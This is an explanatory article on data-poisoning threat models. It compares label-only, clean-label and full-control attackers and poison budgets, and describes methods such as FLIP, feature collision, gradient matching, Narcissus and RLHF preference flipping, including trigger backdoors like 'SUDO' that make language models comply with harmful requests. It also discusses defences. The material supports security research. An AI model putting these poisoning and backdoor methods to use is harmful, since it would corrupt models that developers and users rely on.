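# What a data-poisoning attacker can change, and how much: labels, inputs, insertions and the poison budget

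## What powers does a poisoning threat model give the attacker?

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts some of the data used to train a machine-learning model, without touching the finished model. Someone else trains on that data, and the resulting model has a fault that the attacker chose. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and large language models. Access can be easy to get, because much training data comes from the public web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. For 400 million images, that is about 40,000.

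Every study of poisoning assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker can do, what they know and what they want. Three settings define what the attacker can do: which part of a training example they control, whether they add examples or alter existing ones, and how many they can add or alter. The attackers in two papers that both report "1% poisoning" can be very different.

### Examples and training

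In supervised learning, a training example is a pair (x, y). The features x are the part that the model reads as input, such as the pixels of an image. The label y states the correct answer, such as "dog". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its outputs match the labels well. The usual procedure takes a small batch of examples, measures the gap between outputs and labels (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that shrinks it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give the standard update, which in simplified notation is:

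θ ← θ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L( f(x, θ), y ), summed over the examples (x, y) in the batch B

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size, f(x, θ) for the model's output and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. A data-poisoning attacker can influence training only through that sum. A poisoned example contributes one term each time it comes up, and the attacker can alter that term by changing x, y or both.

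Developers usually train large models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a vast and mostly unlabelled dataset. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset, to fit it to a task or teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The stages draw on different sources, so they expose the developer to different attackers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker could poison pretraining data through the public web and fine-tuning data through outside contractors, but that the feasibility of the contractor route is less well studied.

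### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's general accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an early attack that fed a spam filter "spam" emails full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail too. A targeted attack changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi and Huang, 2018) gives the example of a face-recognition system that misidentifies one chosen person.

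A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a square of white pixels, a word or a situation. In addition to poisoning the training data, somebody has to put the trigger into the model's input after training. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature on predictive models that need control of both training and test data.

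The attack success rate is the fraction of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 images and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer for 950 of them, the rate is 95%. Papers on backdoors normally also report performance on clean inputs, because a developer would reject a model that fails everywhere. For indiscriminate attacks, the natural measure is the rise in test error.

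*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) argues that these terms, which were developed for image classifiers, fit language models less well. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but if an attacker wants a chatbot to include an insult in its replies, measuring success requires a rule for what counts as an insult, and the success rate depends on that rule.

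### The three settings

Here D is the clean training set, n is its size, D′ is the set the victim trains on, and k is the number of examples the attacker corrupts.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by whether they manipulate labels, features, or both. A label-only attacker can change labels but not features, which papers often call label flipping. A clean-label attacker can change features but must leave each example with a label that a reviewer would accept. An attacker with full control can change both freely.

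The reviewer's approval is hard to express mathematically, so formal work uses a distance instead. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker move the features of an example by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Setting ε = 0 gives the label-only attacker, and setting ν = 0 gives the clean-label one. *Witches' Brew* (2020), an attack on image classifiers, uses bounds such as ε = 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which should leave a picture of a dog recognizable as a dog. Such a bound is only a proxy for a human check, and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, found that some attacks presented as clean-label are not.

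A threat model specifies whether the attacker can insert, modify or delete training examples. Insertion adds k examples to the original n, so the poisoned set D′ has n + k examples and the poison share is k/(n + k). Modification replaces or edits k existing examples, so D′ still has n examples and the share is k/n. Deletion removes k examples, so D′ has n − k examples and none of them are poisoned. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all of the literature uses insertion or substitution, and they call deletion understudied.

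For small budgets, the two formulas for the share give nearly the same result. With n = 50,000 and k = 500, modification gives 1% and insertion 0.99%. The difference grows with the budget. To poison half of the final training set, an attacker must modify 25,000 examples or insert 50,000. In general, reaching a share s by insertion takes k = s·n/(1 − s) new examples.

The poison budget is the limit on k, the number of examples the attacker can poison. Some papers state it as a poison count. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) caps the number of inserted samples far below the size of the clean set. Others state it as a poison share. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses a fraction ρ and lets the attacker replace ρn examples, rounded down. The choice of unit matters a great deal across datasets of different sizes, though not for a single dataset of known size,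 and researchers dispute which unit is right.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may not be able to choose k. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) can publish material on the web like anyone else but cannot control which pages end up in the training set. Such an attacker chooses how much to publish, but how much of it gets in depends on chance and the developer's filters.

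Threat models also specify what the attacker knows. Sosnin and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* knows the architecture but not the starting parameters or the batching. This knowledge affects how good a poison the attacker can find among the poisoned datasets that the three settings above allow.

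### Which attackers include which others

We can compare attackers by the sets of poisoned datasets D′ that they could produce from D. If attacker B can produce every dataset that attacker A can, then B includes A, and B's best attack is at least as good as A's because B could always copy A. Sosnin and colleagues formulate the attack as maximising some measure of damage over the reachable datasets, and enlarging that set cannot lower the maximum.

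Full control includes both label-only and clean-label control, because the attacker can choose to leave the features or the labels unchanged. Neither of those two includes the other. A label-only attacker can label an unaltered photograph of a dog "cat", which the clean-label rule forbids, while a clean-label attacker can retouch the dog's pixels, which a label-only attacker cannot. Under the formal definitions, the only dataset that both can produce is the original one.

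An attacker with full control can therefore use any attack that works for a label-only attacker, and a defence proved against full control also holds against the two restricted attackers. Neither inference works in reverse, so a defence proved against label flipping has no guarantee against altered pixels.

The comparison also requires the operation and the budget to match. For the same operation, an attacker with a larger k can do everything an attacker with a smaller k can. But if one attacker can flip 5,000 labels and another can completely rewrite 50 examples, neither can do everything the other can, and only an experiment can show which does more harm to a particular model.

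A "stronger" attacker here has more options, but is not necessarily more worrying. The clean-label attacker is formally weaker than one with full control, but far more people are in a position to be one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that an attacker who doesn't need to control the labels can upload images or send emails and let the victim label them. Vassilev and colleagues give the real example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures supply the labels. *SAGE* adds that clean-label poisons survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

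### A worked example with images

A poison budget stated as a percentage of the whole training set can understate how heavily the attacker can poison a single class. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker may modify 1% of them, or 500 images. Spread evenly, the modified images make up 1% of each class, but if they all belong to the class the attacker cares about, they make up 10% of its 5,000 images.

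*Label-only control.* The attacker takes 500 dog pictures and relabels them "cat". The training set now has 4,500 correctly labelled dogs and 5,500 examples under "cat", about 9% of which show dogs. One dog picture in ten has the wrong label, which pushes the model towards calling dogs cats. The attacker cannot add a trigger to the pictures and has to work with what they already contain. 500 flips may be too few to ruin accuracy on all ten classes, as Vassilev and colleagues warn that indiscriminate label-flipping attacks may need a large percentage of the data.

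*Clean-label control.* Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of a cat as "dog". They choose 500 dog pictures and adjust the pixels slightly, leaving the labels alone. In Shafahi and Huang's method, feature collision, each adjusted picture still looks like a dog to a person but produces nearly the same internal values in the network as the target cat. Training on these pictures makes the network classify those values as "dog", so it classifies the target as "dog" too. Every class still has 5,000 images and every label still looks right, so a reviewer who checks labels against pictures finds nothing wrong.

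An attacker with full control takes 500 pictures from the other nine classes, stamps a small patch in the corner of each and relabels them all "dog". BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first backdoor poisoning attack, used this method in 2017. The pictures show cats, ships and lorries, and the patch is the only thing they reliably share, so the model learns to link it with "dog". The trained model then tends to classify a picture of a ship with the patch as a dog, but still classifies one without the patch as a ship.

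A clean-label attacker could try to plant the same backdoor by adding the patch to images of real dogs. But the dog's own features already predict the label "dog", so the model can largely ignore the patch. This fits with what Vassilev and colleagues say, that clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned samples.

If the attacker could only insert pictures, they would add 500 stamped ones to the untouched 50,000. The "dog" class would then hold 5,000 real dogs and 500 poisoned pictures, so it would again be about 9% poison.

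### Features and labels in language-model data

The distinction between features and labels comes from classification and applies to only some stages of language model training.

| Training data | Features | Label | What a label-only attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining document | No separate part | No separate part | Nothing distinct from the text |
| Fine-tuning example | The prompt | The reference response | The response |
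| Preference example | The prompt and two responses | The choice between the responses | Which response counts as better |

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Each token is therefore both the target for the text before it and part of the input for the text after it. There is no separate label to flip, and whoever writes a document controls all of it. For example, each poisoned document used by Souly and colleagues opens with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, continues with a trigger string, and ends in 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The trigger acts as a feature and the gibberish as a label, but one author writes both as part of the same text. The clean-label condition then reduces to whether the document would pass for ordinary text. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through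 Computational Propaganda* can run a version of this test by applying publicly released data filters to their own material before posting it.

Fine-tuning examples again separate the input (the prompt) from the label (the response). In another experiment, Souly and colleagues paired harmful questions containing a trigger with harmful answers, so that the model would comply with such questions when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. This attack takes full control, because the attacker edits both the prompt and the response. A label-only attacker could rewrite responses but not prompts. A clean-label attacker would change the prompts and keep every response acceptable. That standard is looser here than for photographs, because a prompt can have many good responses and reviewers will disagree about the doubtful ones.

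A preference example consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a judgement about which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model whose scores guide further training. The label is only the judgement, a binary choice. A dishonest rater who can only choose between the two responses is a label-only attacker. Someone who can also write the prompt controls features too, and can put a trigger in it.

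## What can an attacker do by changing only labels?

Changing only labels can be enough to lower a model's accuracy, even though every picture or prompt in the training set stays as the developer collected it. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) investigated how well support vector machines withstand falsified labels in tasks such as spam filtering and intrusion detection. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on each side.

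### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker can choose which labels to flip, whereas careless annotators make mistakes more or less at random. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) treated this choice as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the flips within a given budget that give the trained classifier the highest error. Checking every combination is infeasible, since a set of 1,000 examples allows more than 10⁴¹ ways to flip just 20 labels. They therefore derived an algorithm that searches for a damaging set of flips, and the flips it found significantly reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they tested.

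Chosen label flips do more harm than random ones because their effects add up. Random mistakes partly cancel, since spam labelled "legitimate" pulls the classifier's boundary one way and legitimate email labelled "spam" pulls it the other. An attacker who mislabels only one kind of spam pushes the boundary towards letting that kind through.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

An attacker who changes only labels can plant a backdoor even though its trigger never appears in the training data. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* with an attack they call FLIP.

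Suppose the attacker wants the victim's model to classify any truck with a faint wave pattern over it as a deer. They first train their own models, the "experts", on data with an ordinary backdoor, which consists of copies of all 5,000 truck pictures with the pattern added and the label "deer". The victim never receives these copies. The attacker saves each expert's parameters repeatedly during training to record how a network changes as it learns the backdoor.

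The second step is called trajectory matching. From a saved set of parameters θₖ, the attacker makes two separate training updates. One uses a batch that includes trucks with the pattern, and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses the same batch with the clean pictures put back and with labels that the attacker can adjust, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts those labels to shrink

‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

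which is the squared distance between the two results, relative to the length of the expert's own step. If this were zero at every step, training on clean pictures with the new labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. It never quite gets there. But training responds only to the sum of the gradients in a batch, and well-chosen wrong labels on clean pictures can produce nearly the same sum as pictures with the trigger.

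At this stage the labels are "soft", so a picture can be labeled 60% truck and 40% deer. An annotator has to submit a single class for each picture, so the third step rounds the soft labels to single classes. The attacker scores each picture by how far the percentage for its strongest wrong class exceeds the percentage for its true class, takes the m pictures with the highest scores, and relabels each with that wrong class.

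Jha and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, using a ResNet-32 network. The last three columns give the percentage of truck pictures with the trigger that the model classified as deer.

| Labels flipped | Poison share | Clean accuracy (wave trigger) | Wave pattern | Patches in four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
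| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

Most of this comes from the choice of pictures. When Jha and colleagues relabelled random trucks as deer instead, they needed roughly ten times as many flips to plant the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell quickly. Choosing the pictures whose pixels most closely matched the trigger worked no better than choosing at random.

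The attack's success varies with the dataset and the trigger. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, the attack success rate was 95% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 57% on Tiny-ImageNet, about the same as the 56% reached there with 500 flips. The three-pixel trigger stayed weak throughout. An attacker with full control can add such a trigger to the training pictures, but a label-only attacker has to find clean pictures that imitate the trigger's effect when mislabeled, and for some triggers there may not be enough of them.

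### Finding the flipped labels

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got the same result for the wave pattern, a 99.7% success rate with 1,500 flips. They then asked how a defender with no trusted labels could find the flipped ones.

The usual defences look for odd examples in the internal features of a model trained on the suspect data. This works badly here because the model has already fitted the false labels. Dey and Islam ran a simple check that compares a picture's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. The check scored 0.546 on an attack that relabels dogs as cats when it used the poisoned model's features, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.967 when it used the features of DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels.

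A related check, which compares each picture with the average of every class, removed the truck-to-deer backdoor. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,981 most suspicious pictures and retrained, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. On three other pairs of classes (dog to cat, cat to dog, car to truck), it fell only to about 24%. They suggest the difference depends on how many pictures an attacker could relabel without making them stand out from their neighbours. By this test, no truck in CIFAR-10 passes for a deer, but 265 dogs pass for cats. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only one pair with a count of zero.

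An attacker who knows about the check can choose flips that evade it. On the dog-to-cat pair, deleting 5% of the data then lowered the success rate by only four or five percentage points. But even with no defence, the evasive flips succeeded on fewer than 30% of dogs with the trigger, compared with 95% for an attacker who ignored the check. Dey and Islam's evasive attacker did not redo the trajectory matching to account for stealth, so a better one may exist.

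### Natural combinations as triggers

FLIP needs heavy optimisation because its trigger is absent from the training pictures. An earlier attack by Kangjie Chen and colleagues, which they called a clean-image backdoor, avoids this problem by using a trigger that is already in them. It applies to multi-label classification, where one picture can carry several labels. As *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes it, the attacker picks a combination of categories, such as pedestrian, car and traffic light, and falsifies the labels of the training pictures that contain all of them. If the attacker deletes "traffic light" from those labels, for example, the model may learn to miss traffic lights in that kind of scene. According to Jha and colleagues, the attacker can also make the model report an object that isn't there or mistake one object for another.

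The attacker needs no optimisation to choose the pictures, because the attack relabels whichever ones contain the combination. After training, however, the attacker cannot add the trigger to a picture at will, and has to wait for a suitable scene or stage one. The idea also does not carry over to ordinary single-label tasks, in which a picture has no combination of categories. When Jha and colleagues adapted it to CIFAR-10, it reduced to relabelling random pictures from the source class, the weak baseline that FLIP beat.

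### Flipping preferences

RankPoison, an attack from *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), makes a chatbot give longer answers just by reversing raters' choices between responses. Longer answers would cost users more wherever the provider charges by length.

The attacker first keeps only the pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter response, because flipping the label on such a pair rewards length. From those they keep the pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally, so that the flips do little damage to the model's safety. They then flip the labels on the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset, or about 16,500 of 330,000 comparisons.

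The poisoned model, based on LLaMA-7B, gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. With the same number of flips picked at random, the figures were 57% and 74 tokens. An outside moderation model rated 13.7% of answers harmful after the random flips, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 7.4% for the clean model. Wang and colleagues drew their random flips only from pairs in which the longer response had lost, so every flip favoured longer answers. Purely random errors would presumably have increased length less.

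The effect of changing labels depends on the attacker's goal. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of judgements to favour exclamation marks, the share of answers containing them rose from under 2% to 76%.

They also tried a backdoor. The trigger had to be something users had already typed, so they chose questions beginning with "How" and flipped judgements only on those. The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's for 70% of prompts with the trigger, but also for 54% of prompts without it, so this backdoor was much less specific to its trigger than FLIP's.

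Rando and Tramèr (2023) let their attacker change prompts as well as labels. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to the end of a prompt and flips the label so that the harmful response is marked as preferred. The trained model then complies with harmful requests that contain the word. Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually only rank responses, and that a strange word at the end of a prompt is easy to spot in the data.

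*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 22 language models, also lets the attacker change more than labels, although people often discuss it alongside preference flipping. Both of its attacks add a trigger to the prompt. In one, the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of the dataset. The trigger then lowered the models' helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, but their honesty scores by at most 12. In the other, the attacker rewrites the preferred response in 3% of the dataset so that it mentions a chosen name, such as Tesla.

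The second attack suggests how much an attacker gains from being able to change the prompt. The share of Llama-3-8b's answers that mentioned Tesla rose by about 6 percentage points with the trigger "What do you think?" and by 97 with "SUDO". A label-only attacker cannot switch to a trigger like "SUDO", because they have to use a word that is already common in the prompts. A common word also appears in many prompts the attacker isn't targeting.

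### How far preference flips can reach

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what a set of flips can achieve under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model straight from comparisons without a separate reward model. They simplify the language model to one in which every response has a fixed vector of features and the model's choice depends on a weighted sum of them. Write oᵢ = +1 if the rater preferred the first response in comparison i and −1 otherwise, and Δψᵢ for the difference between the two feature vectors. Flipping that comparison changes the gradient of the loss by exactly

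oᵢ · β · Δψᵢ

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The model's current parameters θ do not appear. Before the flip, the comparison pushes the parameters one way with some weight between 0 and 1. After it, the comparison pushes the opposite way, and the two weights always sum to 1, so the total change is the same at every point in training.

An attacker can therefore calculate each flip's push in advance, and the combined effect of several flips is the sum of their pushes. To steer the model to a target θ†, the attacker looks for flips whose pushes sum to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Yang and colleagues cap the length of a feature vector at 1, so a single push is at most 2β long, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. If β is 0.1 and ‖g†‖ is 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips.

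Even a generous budget may not be enough, because the attacker can only combine the pushes already in the dataset, and some targets can't be reached by any combination. An attacker who can insert comparisons avoids this limit by writing ones that push in the direction they need.

Where the attack is possible, it may need fewer flipped labels than one would expect. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out that a large preference dataset is highly redundant. Suppose a reward model has 4,096 fixed features and trains on 330,000 comparisons. To produce a particular reward model, the attacker has to satisfy 4,096 equations with 330,000 unknowns, so a huge number of different label changes give the same result, and the attacker can search for the smallest. Kusaka and colleagues used this to develop a procedure that reduces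 the number of flips in any existing label-flipping attack. Their proofs assume the attacker can shift the probability of each judgement by any amount, but a real annotator can only flip a label or leave it alone, so the reduction can be smaller in practice.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. The size of a flip's push doesn't depend on the attacker's plan, so a developer can calculate it for every comparison before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the K comparisons with the largest potential impact, and proves bounds on the remaining distortion for any attack of up to K flips. This defense also removes or down-weights honest comparisons, including some of the most informative ones.

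### Who could carry out such an attack?

For the attacks above, an attacker needs more knowledge than access to a labelling website would provide. FLIP's attacker trains expert models on the victim's pictures. Jha and colleagues found that the attack weakens gradually as the attacker knows fewer of those pictures, and that knowing the data matters more than knowing the network. Flips designed for a ResNet-32 still had a 98% success rate on a ResNet-18, but only 40% on a large pretrained vision transformer whose last layer the victim fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues assume access to the entire preference dataset and list this as a limitation.

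Outsourced annotation gives outsiders control over labels. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled ImageNet's more than 14 million images, and Jha and colleagues argue that crowd-sourced labels are noisy enough for a colluding group to mislabel data without anyone noticing. Kusaka and colleagues say that an annotator who can change only the preference label is arguably the most realistic attacker during preference training. Preference flips are also harder to catch than flipped image labels. A truck labelled "deer" is plainly wrong, but honest raters often disagree about two similar responses, and RankPoison selects pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally.

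A single dishonest annotator would still struggle to carry out this attack. Someone who labels a random tenth of CIFAR-10 would see about 150 of the 1,500 images whose labels FLIP's attacker most wants to flip. Even the best 150 flips gave a success rate of only 12%. The annotator could also flip other labels, but those flips would be less useful and would make the annotator's work look worse.

A company or model that supplies all the labels has no such limit. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on clean inputs, using a "teacher" model's outputs as the labels. People had regarded distillation as a defence against backdoors, and they had some reason to. When Jha and colleagues built a teacher with an ordinary backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time, it worked only 0.2% of the time in the student. But when they used FLIP's soft labels as the teacher's outputs, without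 rounding them to a single class, the student acquired the backdoor.

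## What can an attacker do without changing labels?

An attacker who can't change the labels can still mislead the model by changing the inputs. An image network receives a picture as a list of numbers, and changes to those numbers that are too faint for a person to notice can greatly alter the values the network computes. The attacker can therefore alter a picture of a dog so that a reviewer still recognises the dog and accepts the label, while influencing what the network learns to associate with "dog".

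### Feature collision

For feature collision, the attack in the earlier example of the cat and the retouched dogs, Shafahi and Huang find each poison p by solving

p = the x that minimises ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, the picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The base b is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. h(x) stands for the values in the network's next-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to pick a class. The first term pulls the poison's internal values towards the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base. The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

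The method works best against transfer learning, in which the victim takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes most of it and trains only the last layer on new data. Shafahi and Huang retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a public image network, on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and a single poison. They did this with each of 1,099 test pictures as the target. Every attack succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2%. Fitting the poison's label rotates the last layer's boundary between the classes, by 23 degrees on average, which leaves the nearby target on the wrong side. Shafahi and Huang point out that every attack succeeded partly because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison exactly.

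A single poison fails when the victim trains every layer, because the early layers adjust until the poison's internal values look like those of its own class again, while the target's stay where they were. Shafahi and Huang instead used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, this made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The poisons made up only 0.1% of the dataset, but the attack was easier because the victim started from an already trained network.

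### Gradient matching

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues attacked networks that the victim trains from scratch. If the attacker could add the target picture to the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the model the error. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can use gradient matching, which alters the pixels of other pictures so that they push the model's parameters in the same direction. FLIP, the label-only backdoor, also imitates the gradient of training data the attacker can't use, but does so by changing labels instead of pixels.

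Write g_t for the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and g_p for the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce:

g_t = ∇L( f(xᵗ, θ), y_adv )

g_p = Σ ∇L( f(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ ), summed over the P poisoned pictures

The attacker then chooses the pixel changes Δ to minimise

B(Δ, θ) = 1 − ⟨g_t, g_p⟩ / ( ‖g_t‖ · ‖g_p‖ )

xᵗ is the target picture and y_adv the wrong label the attacker wants for it. Each xᵢ is a clean training picture with its correct label yᵢ, and Δᵢ is the change to its pixels. L is the loss, f(x, θ) the model's output and θ the parameters of a clean network that the attacker has trained or downloaded. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attacker matches only the direction because the length of a gradient varies too much over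 the course of training.

The attacker calculates the match at one setting of θ, but the victim's network passes through thousands during training. The match isn't guaranteed to hold at the other settings, but Geiping and colleagues measured it throughout training and found that it mostly does. The training gradient kept pointing towards the attacker's goal in a poisoned model, whereas it pointed away from that goal in a clean one.

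On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale, a ResNet-18 network put the target in the attacker's class 90% of the time. Using the feature-collision objective in the same procedure gave a success rate of 1%. The attacker also has to plan for data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of pictures that most developers use. Poisons designed without it worked every time against a victim who didn't augment, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. Simulating the crops and flips while designing the poisons raised that rate to 91%.

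On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures, the attack succeeded 80% of the time when it altered 0.05% of them by at most 8 per pixel value. It did less well against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network the attacker couldn't inspect. With 0.1% of the pictures poisoned and changes of up to 32 per pixel value, the wrong class ranked first in one run out of five, though it ranked in the top five in every run.

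Filtering out unusual images barely helps the defender. When 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class were poisoned, a filter that removed 500 images from that class caught 248 poisons. Removing 500 at random would have caught about 200. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any single example, made the attack less successful, but lowering its success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20%.

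### Backdoors with correct labels

Feature collision and gradient matching each target one picture. A backdoor attacker needs the model to learn a trigger that works on any picture, and correct labels make this harder because the model can learn to classify the training pictures without using the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) stamped the BadNets patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Even with 1,250 of a class's 5,000 pictures stamped, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

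Their solution was to make the poisoned pictures harder to recognise before adding the patch. In the more effective version, the attacker replaces a picture x with

x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises L( f(x′, θ), y )

which is the small change that most increases the loss of a separately trained network on the correct label y. A person still sees a dog, but the usual signs of a dog now mislead the network, and the patch becomes the easiest way to predict the label. Turner and colleagues checked this by removing the patch from the poisoned training pictures. The finished model's loss on them was high, so it had learned to classify them by the patch.

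With this change, 75 pictures gave a success rate above 50% for half the classes. The ordinary relabelling attack is very effective with 75 pictures on the same dataset, so the clean-label attack is still weaker, but no longer by much. It also gets past a check that exposes relabelled pictures. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 pictures by relabelling, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, and looked through the 300 pictures whose labels fit the classifier's predictions worst. About 20 of the poisons were among them, plainly mislabelled.

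Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, changed the trigger instead. Earlier attackers had picked an arbitrary pattern and then worked to make the model learn it. In Narcissus the attacker computes a pattern that already looks, to a network, like the essence of the target class:

δ* = the δ that minimises Σ L( f_sur(x + δ), c ), summed over known pictures x of class c, with no entry of δ above ε in size

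Here c is the class, δ the pattern, and f_sur a surrogate network that stands in for the victim's. The attacker trains the surrogate on public pictures of other things, then briefly on examples of class c. They need no other part of the victim's dataset, so the attack suits someone who contributes photographs of only one person to a face-recognition system. The attacker adds δ* to a few pictures of class c without changing their labels. At test time nobody is checking for small changes, so the attacker adds the pattern at three times the strength.

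Zeng and colleagues ran the same comparison on three datasets. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Labels changed? | CIFAR-10: 25 images (0.05%) | PubFig faces: 3 images (0.024%) | Tiny-ImageNet: 50 images (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Yes | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| BadNets patch | No | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Blended-in pattern | Yes | 78.0 | 30.2 | 0.5 |
| Blended-in pattern | No | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
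| Label-consistent | No | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Narcissus | No | 97.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 |

The two BadNets rows show most directly how much control over labels helps the attacker. With the same patch and 25 CIFAR-10 pictures, losing that control cut the success rate from 88% to under 3%. Zeng and colleagues report that simply stamping correctly labelled pictures works on CIFAR-10 only when the attacker stamps an extreme share of the class, such as 70%, or 3,500 pictures. The 3.2% for the label-consistent attack is compatible with the results of Turner and colleagues, who needed at least three times as many poisons.

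Narcissus beats the relabelling attacks in every column of the table, which shows that a better trigger can help an attacker more than control of the labels. Narcissus optimises its trigger, while the relabelling attacks in the table use arbitrary ones. An attacker who controls both labels and pixels can do anything a clean-label attacker can, so they could use an optimised trigger too.

### How far may each example change?

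A clean-label attacker has a second budget, the limit on how much each example may change. This is usually a cap, ε, on the change to any single pixel value, but some papers cap the total change instead, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turner and colleagues set that cap at 300. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each one by about 5.4 brightness levels.

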